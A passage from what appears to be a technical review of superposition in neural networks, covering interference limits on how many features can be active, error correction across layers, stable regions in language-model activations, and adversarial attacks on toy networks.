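The expected-count criterion requires more width than the all-correct criterion because many outputs share the same readouts. In the example, a layer with 18 active features and a threshold of 1.5 computes conjunctions for about 18 million pairs with exactly one active member. The interference sums for these pairs combine only 18 active readouts with a million inactive ones, so the highest sum is the largest deviation among the 18 plus the largest among the million, about 7.7 spreads. If the errors of the 18 million pairs were independent, the highest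 sum would be about 8.2 spreads.

The difference in width is modest, but the pattern of errors changes completely. If an active feature has the correct readout of 1, a conjunction that pairs it with an inactive feature goes wrong only when the inactive readout exceeds 0.5, which is 7.5 spreads and almost never happens. If interference raises the active readout to 1.2, an inactive readout of 0.3 is enough, and on average about three of the million inactive features have one. With an active readout of 1.25, about 80 inactive features have a high enough readout to cause an error, and with 1.3, about 1,300 do. At least one active readout reaches 1.2 on about one input in 40, 1.25 on one in 700, and 1.3 on one in 18,000. At this load, the average is about one wrong output per input, but roughly nine inputs in ten have none. Most of the errors occur on a few inputs where one unusually high active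 readout makes many conjunctions wrong.

An extreme simulation by Li and colleagues shows how much the two measures can differ. It had 1,024 active features, 1,024⁶⁴ features in total (a 193-digit number), and a threshold of 1.5. They could simulate this because success depends only on the few most extreme readouts, which can be drawn directly without building the layer. At 1.5 times the central width, all 4,096 random draws were entirely correct, but exact integration gave an expected number of wrong outputs of about 2.8 × 10¹⁹.

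No network has that many features, and Li and colleagues describe the case as a mathematical stress test. A milder form of the problem appears at smaller sizes. With 1,024 active features out of 1,024⁴, or about a trillion, and 1.35 times the central width, 2.7% of draws had an error. The true average was 0.33 wrong outputs per input, so an input that fails has about twelve of them. The average estimated from 4,096 draws was 0.06, with a standard error of only 0.01. The sample happened to contain none of the worst bursts, so the estimate was too low by a factor of five and the standard error was too small to show it.

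If a test on 4,096 independent inputs produces no errors, the failure rate for inputs of that kind is below about 0.07% with 95% confidence. The test puts no useful limit on how many outputs could be wrong when a failure does occur. The failure rate is the right measure if a single wrong output makes the whole answer worthless, but if each additional wrong output does more harm, the number of wrong outputs per failure matters as well.

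Average accuracy is even less informative, because nearly all conjunctions involve two inactive features and are easy to get right. The fraction of wrong outputs vanishes as d/k grows, regardless of the number of features. At the centre of the transition with 1,024 active features out of a trillion, 85% of inputs have at least one wrong conjunction, but the expected fraction of wrong conjunctions is 7 × 10⁻²².

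Li and colleagues recommend recording each input's slack, which is how close it came to causing an error. For conjunctions with a threshold of 1.5, the slack is 1.5 minus the highest active readout and the highest inactive readout. Because slack varies continuously, it can show that a layer is close to making an error even if the layer makes none on the test set. Its distribution can also be used to estimate failure rates too small to observe directly. Calculating slack in a trained network requires knowing the feature directions and which features are truly active.

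### Chosen combinations fail much earlier

All the limits so far assume that the active features are chosen at random, without regard to their directions. An adversary can instead pick features whose directions all point partly towards the same target, so that interference grows in proportion to k rather than √k.

In the example, the overlap of a random direction with a fixed target has a typical size of 1/64. Among a million directions, the eight that overlap most with the target have overlaps about 4.3 to 4.9 times that size, which add up to about 0.56. Eight active features chosen this way are therefore enough to make a typical inactive feature a false positive at a threshold of one half. If the active features are chosen at random, it takes about 45 of them for the expected number of false positives among all million features to reach one.

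For conjunctions with a threshold of 1.5, Li and colleagues proved that computing them correctly for every combination of up to k active features requires a width proportional to k²·ln m. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) found the same contrast between nearly all combinations and every combination when recovering features. With suitable directions, a threshold readout recovers nearly all random combinations as long as k is small compared with d/ln m. For Gaussian directions, recovering every combination requires k to be at most of order √d, and their proof guarantees recovery only up to about k = √(d/ln m).

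They also give an exact test of whether a particular set of directions can handle up to k active features. For directions of length 1, the test adds up each feature's k largest positive overlaps with other features and the sizes of its k − 1 largest negative ones. If the total is below 1 for every feature, there are thresholds that read every combination of up to k features correctly. If it reaches 1 for any feature, some combination is misread whatever the thresholds are. The positive overlaps measure how far other features can raise the readout when the feature is absent, and the negative ones measure how far they can lower it when the feature is present. For a typical feature in the example, the total first exceeds 1 at k = 8.

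Spreading the directions more evenly helps, but only to a limited extent. In an equiangular tight frame, all pairs of directions overlap by the same amount, the smallest that the numbers of features and dimensions allow. Ivanitskiy and colleagues show that when there are many more features than dimensions, the worst-case limit for such a frame is about ½√d active features. That would be 32 in the example, if such a frame exists for a million features.

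Garg and colleagues proved that the width must grow roughly as k² for any linear design, even if the vector that reads a feature differs from the direction that stores it. If one fixed linear readout per feature has to be right for every combination of k features, the width must be at least proportional to (k²/ln k)·ln(m/k), and a width of order k²·ln m is enough. Random directions achieve the sufficient width because their overlaps are then all below ε/k, so even k overlaps with the same sign add up to less than the permitted error ε.

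To prove how much width is necessary, Garg and colleagues use the table of all overlaps between readout vectors and storage directions. After rescaling, this table has 1s on its diagonal, and its rank is at most d. By a known result, a large table of low rank with 1s on its diagonal must have a sizeable entry elsewhere. This applies to every large subset of the features, so each subset contains an interfering pair. A theorem about graphs then implies that there are enough interfering pairs for some feature to have at least 2k interfering partners. At least k of these push its readout in the same direction, and activating them together produces an error. For k below √m, the width requirement still holds when features are on or off and each readout has its own threshold, bias and increasing activation function.

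Real inputs lie between random combinations of features and combinations chosen to do the most damage, because features active on the same text are related in meaning but not selected to cause errors. Directions in trained models also do worse than random ones in the worst case. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) reports that for all 40 published dictionaries of directions, the load at which some feature is certain to be unreadable in some cases was 4 to 40 active features lower than for random directions of the same shape. An unfamiliar combination could therefore cause errors at a load that is harmless for typical inputs, but worst-case results do not show how often this happens.

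### What other decoders could recover

A threshold readout evaluates one feature, or one pair, at a time and treats all other active features as noise. Other decoders search for a whole set of features that explains the activation. Once such a decoder has identified an active feature, it can account for that feature's contribution everywhere else and so remove the interference.

Two standard examples come from compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse lists from few measurements. ℓ₁ minimisation picks the list of feature values with the smallest total size among those that reproduce the activation exactly. The Lasso allows an imperfect reproduction and penalises total size. Li and colleagues compare the limits of both methods with those of threshold readouts, for random directions and typical combinations. The last column gives the largest number of active features, to first order,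 for the example with a width of 4,096 and a million features.

| Decoder | Width needed | Active features in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold readout, fixed at one half | 4k·L0² | 37 |
| Threshold readout, best threshold | k(L1 + L0)² | 62 |
| Lasso | 2k·ln(m − k) | About 150 |
| ℓ₁ minimisation, no negative values | 2k·ln(m/k) | About 250 |

In the worst case the difference is larger. Garg and colleagues contrast their near-quadratic requirement with the classical result that, for suitable directions, ℓ₁ minimisation recovers every combination of k features with a width proportional to k·ln(m/k). With between about 62 and 250 active features, threshold readouts of the example layer would thus fail, but its activation would still determine which features are active. A researcher who had the correct directions could recover them with a better decoder. The next layer cannot run such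 a decoder in a single step, so its own computation would still be wrong.

If two sets of active features produce the same activation, as with the three vectors in a plane, no decoder can distinguish them. Shi and colleagues note that the guarantees of compressed sensing depend on properties of the directions, and that these properties have to be checked because even directions that are as far apart as possible can cancel in this way.

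A different way of storing the features raises the theoretical limit much further. Li and colleagues describe a code that numbers the features from 1 to m and stores the coefficients of a polynomial that is zero at the numbers of the active features and at least 1 at all the others. It uses only 2k dimensions for k active features, so 4,096 dimensions would hold 2,048 active features, and one threshold unit can compute each conjunction. But the coefficients are huge compared with the margins, so slight noise would ruin it. The limits of order d/ln m therefore apply to random linear codes with threshold readouts, not to every possible network.

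The formulas also assume that every active feature has the value 1. If the values differ and the directions are random, the sum of the squared values replaces k in the spread, so a few strong features can interfere as much as many weak ones. For conjunctions with a threshold of 1.5, Li and colleagues showed that the chance of a single error has the same leading behaviour for many kinds of random direction besides those with Gaussian entries. Whether the all-correct threshold also carries over is an open problem. The theorems cover one layer that reads a correctly formed activation, but in a deep network errors pass from one layer to the next.

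A separate limit applies to the number of outputs a network can compute. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, consider networks that can be set up to compute any chosen list of pairwise conjunctions. The network's parameters must hold enough bits to specify the list. With a fixed number of bits per parameter, d neurons can therefore compute at most about d²/ln d outputs, even if no input has more than two active features. If the neurons only have to store features, the number they can store is exponential in d.

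Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to this limit and makes no errors, but it assumes a small fixed cap on the number of active features. Raising the cap to k multiplies the size of their network by about k·2^k·ln m, though other constructions need not have this exponential factor. Their guarantee of exact computation covers only inputs whose number of active features is within the cap for which the network was built.

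## Whether errors are corrected or grow from layer to layer

The limits in the previous section leave out the errors that earlier layers of a deep network pass to later ones. Borobia and colleagues point out that when features outnumber dimensions, linear readouts cannot recover all the values exactly, but thresholded readouts can recover exactly which features are active. A deep network can therefore stop errors from building up if it applies something like a threshold often enough, while the errors are still small.

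### How noise grows without correction

The simplest task that Adler and Shavit consider is relabelling every feature from one layer to the next, so that feature 1 might become feature 7. A single matrix reads all the features, permutes the readouts and writes them back as an activation. The result is the correct new activation plus all the readout errors, each written along a feature direction.

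Inactive features also contribute to this second term, because the weights that read and rewrite them are always present. Suppose the feature directions are random in a layer of width d, and each of the m readouts has an error of size e. Each error affects every other feature's readout with a weight of about 1/√d, and the m contributions, which have mixed signs, add up to about e·√(m/d). With a width of 4,096 and a million features, √(m/d) is about 16. If 40 features are active, readout errors of about 0.1 grow to 1.5 in the next layer, which is more than an active feature's value of 1, and to 24 in the layer after that.

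Estimating only the errors of the 40 active features would miss nearly all of this growth. An experiment on a network with a single hidden layer would miss it too, because errors multiply only when a later layer reads them and writes them again.

A ReLU can slow the growth of errors. If each feature uses a small set of neurons, and small noise can't switch on a neuron without an active feature, then noise gets through only at neurons that active features have switched on. The noise there comes from all the features that share those neurons. With k of m features active and a layer width of d, each layer adds an error of about √(km)/d to the active features. Over L layers these errors add up like a random walk, to √L times that amount, instead of multiplying. With 40 active features out of 10,000 and a width of 4,096, the error is about 0.15 per layer and 0.5 after ten layers. With 160 active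 features it is twice as large. The errors stay small only if m is far below d²/k, so handling ten times as many active features at the same width reduces the total number of features the network can compute with to a tenth.

### A layer that computes ANDs of pairs

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) proved in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* that deep networks can compute with more features than neurons, as long as at most s features are active at any step. Apart from logarithmic factors, a network of width d can handle about d^1.5/s³ features per layer, so doubling s cuts that number to an eighth. The networks alternate between layers that compute and layers that clean up errors.

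The computing layer outputs the AND of pairs of features. Each neuron connects to each feature at random with probability p and has a bias of −1. After the ReLU, it outputs the number of active features it connects to minus 1, or zero if there are none. The AND of two features is read as the average output of all neurons that connect to both. If only these two features are active, each of those neurons outputs exactly 1. Other active features connected to the same neurons can only raise the average.

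Hänni and colleagues set p to log²m/√d, which shrinks as the layer widens, so for a fixed cap the errors approach zero. This formula does not work at the width of current models. For a million features and a width of 4,096, it gives about 3, but a probability cannot exceed 1. The table instead uses p = 0.05, so each pair of features would share about ten neurons at that width. It lists the average readout for a pair when neither, one or both of its features are active.

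| Active features in total | Neither of the pair active | One active | Both active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 1.20 |
| 11 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 1.45 |
| 21 | 0.39 | 1.00 | 1.95 |

With 11 active features, the readout for a typical pair with one active member reaches a threshold of 0.5. With 21, it reaches 1, the same as for a true AND when nothing else is active. The gap between the last two columns hardly changes, so a threshold that rose with the number of active features could still separate the two cases on average, but a fixed threshold can't.

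The layer can also overload later layers. Among k active features there are k(k − 1)/2 active pairs, so if a network computes every pair, 10 active inputs produce 45 active outputs and 20 produce 190. An input with few active features can therefore lead to too many several layers later, so the theorem for deep networks requires every intermediate layer to stay within the cap, not just the input.

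Hänni and colleagues also show that a layer with random weights can compute the ANDs, but their proof requires activations of a fixed length. A small extra network brings short activations up to that length by adding a vector. When more than s features are active, the activation can be too long, and padding cannot shorten it.

### Cleaning up between layers

If AND layers fed directly into one another, their errors could grow exponentially, so Hänni and colleagues put a correcting layer after each one. The correcting layer reads every feature and adds each readout, with random signs, to a random set of about √(d/s) neurons assigned to that feature. It then rounds each neuron to a whole number between −2 and 2. The rounding function is a staircase built from ReLUs, flat within 1/3 of each whole number and steep in between, so it removes any error smaller than 1/3.

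This layer can fail in two ways, which Hänni and colleagues call interference and collision. In an interference failure, the readout errors that reach a neuron add up to more than 1/3 and push it onto the wrong step. Each neuron sums the errors of about m/√(sd) features, and the total grows as √k. A neuron that should output 0 may then output 1, the same value an active feature would have produced.

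A collision occurs when the sum of the active features at a neuron falls outside −2 to 2, so the rounding cuts it off. This takes at least three active features at one neuron, and the chance of that grows roughly as k³. To keep collisions harmless, the proof assumes that s is below the cube root of the width d, which is 16 when d is 4,096.

In a layer of 4,096 neurons, interference would cause errors before out-of-range sums did. With a cap of 16 active features, each feature writes to 16 neurons. Even with 64 features active, only about two neurons would have a sum outside the range. But if the layer had 8,192 features, each neuron would add up 32 readout errors of about 0.06 with only 16 features active. Their typical total would be 0.35, which is more than the rounding can remove. The guarantee needs much wider layers, and the construction is better evidence about how correction fails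 than about the load at which a real model would fail.

Rounding also depends on a clear gap between the readouts of active and inactive features. Hänni and colleagues proved that when readouts can come arbitrarily close to the dividing line between them, there may be no layer that makes the AND of two features separable, even if each feature is separable individually. This is another reason why features on an overloaded input can stay readable when the next layer can no longer compute with them.

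Adler and Shavit remove errors completely at each stage, using codes that contain only 0s and 1s. To read a feature, their network averages the neurons in that feature's code. With at most two active features, this average is about 1 for an active feature and no more than about 1/log m for an inactive one, so a threshold of 1/2 recovers the input exactly. In the relabelling task, they make the layer wide enough to keep the noise on each neuron below 1/4. A few ReLU steps then turn everything below 1/2 into 0 and everything near 1 into 1. Because no error remains, any number of stages can be stacked.

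To compute ANDs, the network gives each output its own code, and both inputs to that AND write to the code. A bias of −1 and a ReLU leave a signal only where both inputs have written, and the network then averages, rewrites and thresholds the result. The codes have no negative entries, so overload in this design would at first cause false positives but no misses, as in a Bloom filter.

A network built for ten active features needs about 1,300 times as many neurons as one built for two, by the exponential factor given in the previous section. One part of Adler and Shavit's construction already has to guard against a small overload. Some features are inputs to many ANDs, and if two such features were active together, the interference would be what Adler and Shavit call catastrophic. They add a gate solely to detect this case.

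### False positives that count as features

In both designs, a layer erases errors below some tolerance and passes on larger ones as if they were real features. A calculation can illustrate the effect over several layers, though it assumes better correction than a real layer could provide.

Take the previous section's example, with a width of 4,096 and a million features in random directions. Each layer reads every feature, sets those above 1/2 to exactly 1 and the rest to 0, and writes the result along new random directions. This would require a threshold unit for every feature. Thresholding removes interference below 1/2, but a false positive has the value 1 from then on and adds to the interference in the next layer. The table assumes that each layer produces the average number of false positives for the number of features active at that point, and ignores misses.

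| Features truly active | False positives after 1 layer | After 3 layers | After 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.008 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 45 | 0.9 | About 4 | About 300 |
| 64 | 32 | About 100,000 | Hundreds of thousands |

With 45 active features, a test of the first layer would find only about one false positive among a million features, but eight layers later the false positives far outnumber the real features. The transition to overload is therefore sharper across many layers than in a single layer. Computation would collapse at different depths on different inputs, because many inputs have no false positive in the first layer.

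The runaway growth of errors depends on later layers passing on whatever is active. In a layer that computes ANDs, a false positive has no effect unless the other input to an AND is also active, and most false positives have no effect on a layer that uses only a few thousand of the features. A trained network might contain enough of this filtering to prevent a collapse, or its error correction might be far weaker than assumed in the calculation.

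### Flat regions in trained language models

If trained models correct errors in this way, small changes to an activation should fade in later layers, and larger ones should persist. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, tested this on OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They took the activations of two prompts after the first layer and moved from one to the other in 50 equal steps. At each step, they ran the rest of the model and measured how far the final layer's output had moved.

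For pairs of dissimilar prompts, the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. For similar prompts in the smallest Qwen2 model, it changed at a nearly constant rate. In tests with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was sharper in larger models and became sharper during training. In models with random weights, the output changed at an almost constant rate, so models learn the flat regions. The jump was smoother when the change was made after the seventh layer instead of the first. Gemma models were an exception to the pattern.

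A flat region could also come from general robustness unrelated to features. If it instead comes from error correction for superposition, the model should let changes along feature directions through more easily than changes along other directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this on six models with about 2 to 9 billion parameters. They rotated an activation at layer 2 towards a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, and recorded the angle at which the resulting change near the end of the model passed a set threshold.

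Their main candidates for feature directions came from matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They compared each direction with mixtures of two directions and fitted the angles to the curve

x^c + y^c = 1.

Here x and y are the components of the change along the two directions, each divided by the size that reaches the threshold by itself. If the exponent c is 2, the model responds only to the overall size of the change, measured in these units. If c is very large, each direction has an independent threshold. With an exponent of 2, the model can't favour more directions than there are dimensions, so correction in superposition requires a larger exponent.

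| Directions | Mean exponent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| From matched prompts | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| Found by searching for large effects | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Differences between random activations | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Principal components of activations | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

These figures are for Gemma 2 9B. For directions from matched prompts, the mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across the other models and variations of the method. The result is consistent, but the effect is small. With an exponent of 2.3, an equal mixture of two directions has to be about 5% larger than either one alone to reach the threshold, compared with 41% if the thresholds were independent.

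The true effect may be stronger, because the candidate directions probably only roughly match the model's features. In a small artificial network with known features, the exponent was 3 to 3.4 for the true directions and 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. But Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also report that preliminary searches for the directions with the highest exponents found some that did not otherwise behave like features. They acknowledge that the flat regions could come from a mechanism that returns unusual activations to the range seen in normal text without detecting individual features.

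Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, report results closer to this last explanation. They moved activations of Llama, OLMo and Qwen models around circles of fixed length and measured how fast the output of later layers changed. Activations from real text lie in basins, where the output changes slowly, and a barrier of faster change separates most pairs of real activations. Artificial activations with the same mean and covariance usually share a single basin. Barrier height distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with an AUROC of at least 0.94 in every model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

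The basins also affect what the models write. When Finlayson and colleagues pushed the activation at the first token of a response into a basin associated with refusals, Llama 3 8B Instruct refused a harmless request. They also steered a Llama model from English into Chinese. They used only the shape of the basins, with no tuning, to choose a steering strength for each token that would move the activation to the bottom of the Chinese basin. On general web text, the most likely next token was in Chinese 78% of the time, compared with 75% for the best fixed strength.

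### Why one perturbation is not many features

These experiments support the view that the response stays flat for small perturbations and then rises faster, at least when the perturbations are made in early layers. The evidence that the rise is sudden comes mainly from the jumps between dissimilar prompts and the barriers between basins. The exponents do not measure how sudden it is, because Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim set the threshold at half the largest response, whatever the shape of the curve.

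None of the three studies, however, raises the number of active features while keeping each at its usual strength. If an activation is the sum of 40 equally strong features with nearly perpendicular directions, adding one more feature at that strength rotates the activation by about 9 degrees. Rotating it by 30 degrees towards a single feature makes that feature nearly four times as strong as the others, so such a test shows how a model responds to one feature that is far too strong.

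Doubling the number of active features from 40 to 80 would rotate the activation by 45 degrees, but the change would consist of 40 features at normal strength. A correcting layer should keep all 40, since each would be above its threshold if it were alone. The extra features would do damage by increasing interference at every readout. A model could therefore tolerate a large random perturbation and still fail on a smaller change made of real features.

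Moving from one prompt's activation to another's comes closer to overload, because the midpoint contains the features of both prompts, each at half strength. Janiak and colleagues found that the output tends to jump there from one prompt's output to the other's. The second prompt's features have little effect while they are weak and take over once they are strong enough, so the jump reflects the relative strength of the two sets of features, not a limit on how many can be active. The jump also leads from one normal output to another, whereas overload would turn a correct output into a wrong one.

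The basins suggest how such an error could go unnoticed. Finlayson and colleagues found that artificial activations often shrink as they pass through a layer, while real ones grow moderately. At the layer where this difference was clearest, it separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00, depending on the model. But the artificial activations gradually came to behave like real ones over later layers. If overloaded activations behave the same way, the model may move them into basins that belong to other inputs. The later layers would then look normal and the output would be fluent but wrong, so any sign of the overload would be clearest in the layers soon after it began.

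## Experiments on small networks with known features

One could test overload directly by training a small network with known features on inputs with few active features, then counting its errors on inputs with many. A brief search of preprints found no confirmed example of this experiment. The closest is work by Borobia and colleagues, who trained 400 small networks at set sparsities and defined the probability that thresholded readouts recover exactly the right features when a given number are active. However, their main results are worst-case limits rather than error rates as more features become active. The next closest evidence comes from attacks on toy networks, which also make many features active at once.

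### Attacks that activate many features weakly

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, used the toy model of Elhage and colleagues with 100 equally important features in 20 dimensions. They trained 30 networks on inputs of different densities, from every feature active down to 10% active on average. To attack an input, they added a little noise and then took one step, a tenth as long as the average input, in the direction that most increased the reconstruction error.

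Networks trained on sparser inputs packed more features into each dimension and were more vulnerable to attack. Shi and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.99 between packing and vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis also drew the overlaps between features as a graph and marked which features were active on particular inputs. Ordinary inputs activated a few features that hardly interfered with each other, while attacked inputs activated many interfering features at once.

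The features added by the attack are very weak, even though it looks like overload. With ten features active at strengths between 0 and 1, an attack spread evenly over the other 90 would give each a value of about 0.02. The sum of squared values determines the spread of random interference, and the attack would add only 1% to that sum, increasing the spread by about half a percent. As in the worst-case theorems, the damage comes from the choice of features, since activating the same number at random and at the same strength would have almost no effect.

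Gorton and Lewis tested each network only at the density it was trained on, so they never tested a sparsely trained network on dense inputs. They acknowledge that varying the test inputs between networks complicates the comparison, but argue that this should work against their finding, because sparser inputs leave fewer ReLUs open to an attack.

The one exception to the trend was a dip in vulnerability at the densities where features formed opposite pairs, two to a dimension. A likely reason is that each feature then overlaps with only one other, so an attacker cannot add up many small contributions. The same arrangement allows a simple prediction for overload. If 40 features fill 20 dimensions in opposite pairs and k of them are active at random, an active feature is misread only if its opposite is active too, which has probability (k − 1)/39.

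| Features active | Active features that are misread | Inputs with no error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% | 97% |
| 4 | 8% | 85% |
| 8 | 18% | 42% |
| 12 | 28% | 9% |
| 16 | 38% | 0.5% |

The error rate per feature rises linearly. For random directions, the rise was steep because it came from the thin tail of a bell curve. Here, each feature's interference has only one possible source, so there is no such tail. There are also no false positives, because all the overlaps are negative. A trained network's error rate could therefore rise more gradually than the random-direction formulas predict, depending on the arrangement the network has learned.

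Stevinson and colleagues chose a task for which they could calculate the best attack exactly. Each input lists evidence for several classes. The network has to pass this evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes, then name the class with the largest total. Because the right answer depends only on simple sums, they could recompute it after each attack and count only the attacks that fooled the network without changing the answer. The attacks' close match with the calculated optimum, described earlier, was only slightly weaker for 90 classes in 30 dimensions than for six in two. Random perturbations did not match it. As a control, they gave the layer as many dimensions as classes. The class directions then became perpendicular, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

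When attacks made for one network were tried on others trained independently, their success rate rose from 5% to 98% as correlations in the training inputs pushed the networks towards the same arrangement of features. The training data may therefore largely determine which combinations of features are harmful. If so, two models trained on similar data would tend to fail on the same inputs, and comparing their outputs would be a poor way to catch those failures.

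### What training against attacks changes

If overlap causes the vulnerability, training a network on attacked inputs should reduce the overlap. Gorton and Lewis trained a second set of toy networks on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. These networks stored fewer features per dimension, and in the pair they examined closely, the average overlap was about half as large.

Elimadi looked at which features adversarial training removes. The inputs had 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, with the strong ones scaled up thirty times as much. At four sparsity levels from 78% to 90%, networks trained on attacked inputs dropped exactly the 70 weak features. Networks trained normally at 88% and 90% sparsity dropped none. This result depends heavily on the experiment's design. At 90% sparsity, the permitted attack is about five times as large as the value of an active weak feature, so a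 network has little chance of telling such a feature from an attack. The experiment shows how adversarial training can reduce superposition by removing features that are too weak to protect from attack. It doesn't test whether the network can then handle more of the remaining features being active at once.

The effect can also go the other way. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimated the effective number of features in image classifiers. They trained an SAE on a layer, calculated each latent's share of the total activation over many inputs, and took the exponential of the entropy of these shares. Ten latents with equal shares count as ten features, but if one latent accounts for nearly all the activation, the count is close to one. Adversarial training as much as doubled this number when the classifier had to distinguish two classes,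 and cut it by up to 60% when there were ten. Networks with eight hidden units lost features on every task, while networks with 512 gained them even with ten classes. Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity adds features for defence and that one without it must drop some.

This account is consistent with the toy results, since 100 features in 20 dimensions leave no spare capacity. The results for ResNet-18, an image classifier, are harder to reconcile. Gorton and Lewis found that SAEs reconstructed the activations of more robust versions more accurately, which they took as a sign of less superposition. Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training led to fewer effective features in the early layers but far more in the later ones, at least at full width. Task difficulty might explain the difference, since Gorton and Lewis used ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes,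 and Bereska and colleagues used CIFAR-10, which has ten.

The two measures also differ. Shi and colleagues point out that reconstruction error has untested confounds, and the entropy count describes a whole dataset. Neither measure estimates how many features are active on one input, so even with a settled answer we would learn little about how well a network tolerates many active features at once.

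Another experiment by Bereska and colleagues bears more directly on load, though they varied the width of the network instead of the activity of its features. They compressed small transformers that reverse or sort short sequences. The effective number of features settled at 12 for reversal and 10 for sorting. When they made the layers narrower than that, the networks represented fewer features instead of starting to overlap them, and performance eventually collapsed. They attribute this to the tasks needing much the same features on every input, which would make interference constant. If they are right, a network whose features are nearly always active cannot use superposition, however it is trained.

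### Interference that helps

The main objection to the Bloom-filter picture is that learned directions, unlike hash positions, are not random. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the toy model on real text instead of independent random features. The features were the 10,000 most frequent words in a set of Wikipedia articles, excluding words like "the", and each was active if its word occurred anywhere in a passage. The networks exploited the strong correlations in word use.

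In these networks, a feature's direction can be shorter than 1. If its length is ℓ and its value is a, the feature contributes only ℓ²a to its own readout, and the rest must come from other active features. In the simplest case, the network has no ReLU and the correlations are so strong that all inputs lie in a space of at most d dimensions. The interference then equals (1 − ℓ²)a, the missing part of the signal. Real text only approximates this case, so the networks also use a ReLU and a negative bias to remove interference that doesn't match the missing signal.

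The network could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only active word. Reconstruction was much better in passages that also contained words that usually occur with it, such as the band members' surnames, and context helped in 81% of the passages containing "Beatles". "December" likewise adds to the readout of "Christmas", but if all twelve months are present, their contributions nearly cancel and cause no false positive.

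Helpful interference is strongest when the layer is narrow or when training penalises large weights, as is common for language models. The penalty favours sharing directions in this way because it requires a total squared weight equal only to the number of dimensions, while storing every feature separately at full length requires one equal to the number of features. The effect is not universal. In one network with 800 dimensions, a linear readout sufficed for the 522 most frequent words, but another 4,073 needed a nonlinear readout to filter out interference.

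As an extreme case, suppose features come in groups of ten that always occur together, and the ten members of a group share one direction, each with length 1/√10. When the whole group is active, each member adds 0.1 to every readout in the group, so all ten readouts are 1. Two hundred active features that make up 20 complete groups interfere with other groups only as much as 20 unrelated features would. At a width of 4,096, the spread of the interference is 0.07, compared with 0.22 for 200 unrelated features. But if one member of a group is active without the others, all ten readouts are 0.1. Its readout falls below a threshold of one half because too few members of the group are active, and no decoder could identify which of the ten it was.

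With weaker correlations, whether a given number of active features causes overload can depend on which features they are. Prieto and colleagues found that the months lie on a circle in calendar order, because neighbouring months tend to occur in the same text. For example, five features could be arranged like this in two dimensions, 72 degrees apart, each with length 1 and value 1 when active. A feature counts as active if its readout exceeds 0.4.

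| Features active | Readouts of active features | Highest inactive readout | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 0.31 | All right |
| Two neighbours | 1.31, 1.31 | −0.50 | All right |
| Three in a row | 0.50, 1.62, 0.50 | −1.31 | All right |
| Two that are not neighbours | 0.19, 0.19 | 0.62 | Both missed, one false positive |

Three active features cause no errors when their combination is familiar, but when two appear in an unfamiliar combination, the network misses both and falsely detects the feature that lies between them on the circle. The activation is identical to what that feature would produce by itself at 62% strength, so later layers cannot distinguish the two cases. Counting the active features would not reveal the error either, because the count would be 1.

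The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, described earlier, put features that occur together at right angles, which seems to contradict this. Prieto and colleagues attribute the difference to the data in the older experiments, where the correlated features had no low-dimensional pattern for a network to exploit. Under both arrangements, unfamiliar combinations of features should cause harmful interference. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) suggest that marine biology and abstract algebra could reuse the same dimensions because hardly any text is about both. A text about both would then cause interference even with few features active. Prieto and colleagues also note that helpful interference no longer lines up with the signal when the correlations in new inputs differ from those in training.

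In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested several readout methods on unfamiliar combinations of features, without raising the limit on how many were active. They mixed known features into a smaller number of dimensions with a fixed matrix and withheld the test combinations from training. With up to 500 features, a linear classifier trained to detect one feature was right 83% of the time. A method that learned the directions and then searched for a sparse explanation of each input was right 92% of the time. Given the true directions, the same kind of search was right about 97% of the time at every size up to 10,000 features. SAEs did poorly, mainly because they had learned the wrong directions.

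So a readout can fail on unfamiliar combinations even when only the usual number of features are active and the activation still contains the information it needs. In this case, that is partly because a classifier can use the presence of one feature to detect another if the two always occur together in training. Since the matrix was fixed, the experiment doesn't test whether a network's own later layers would fail on the same inputs.

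### Whether trained networks compute with shared neurons

The predictions about overloaded computation assume that trained networks compute in superposition, which is disputed. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to output the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. Its error was lower than that of a network that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the others, so they concluded that it computed more functions than it had neurons.

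Bhagat and colleagues disagreed, in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*. Shi and colleagues recount the argument. The network had a connection that carried the input past the neurons, and the inputs arrived along random directions that overlapped slightly. Together, these made the task equivalent to computing

ReLU(x) + Mx,

where the matrix M contains the small overlaps. When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the advantage over the simple solution disappeared, even if they began with a network trained on the original task. As they varied the size of the entries in M, the advantage peaked at about 0.03. Their curves come from single runs without error bars, and they do not fully explain how the network uses M. But the result at zero is hard to square with the original interpretation.

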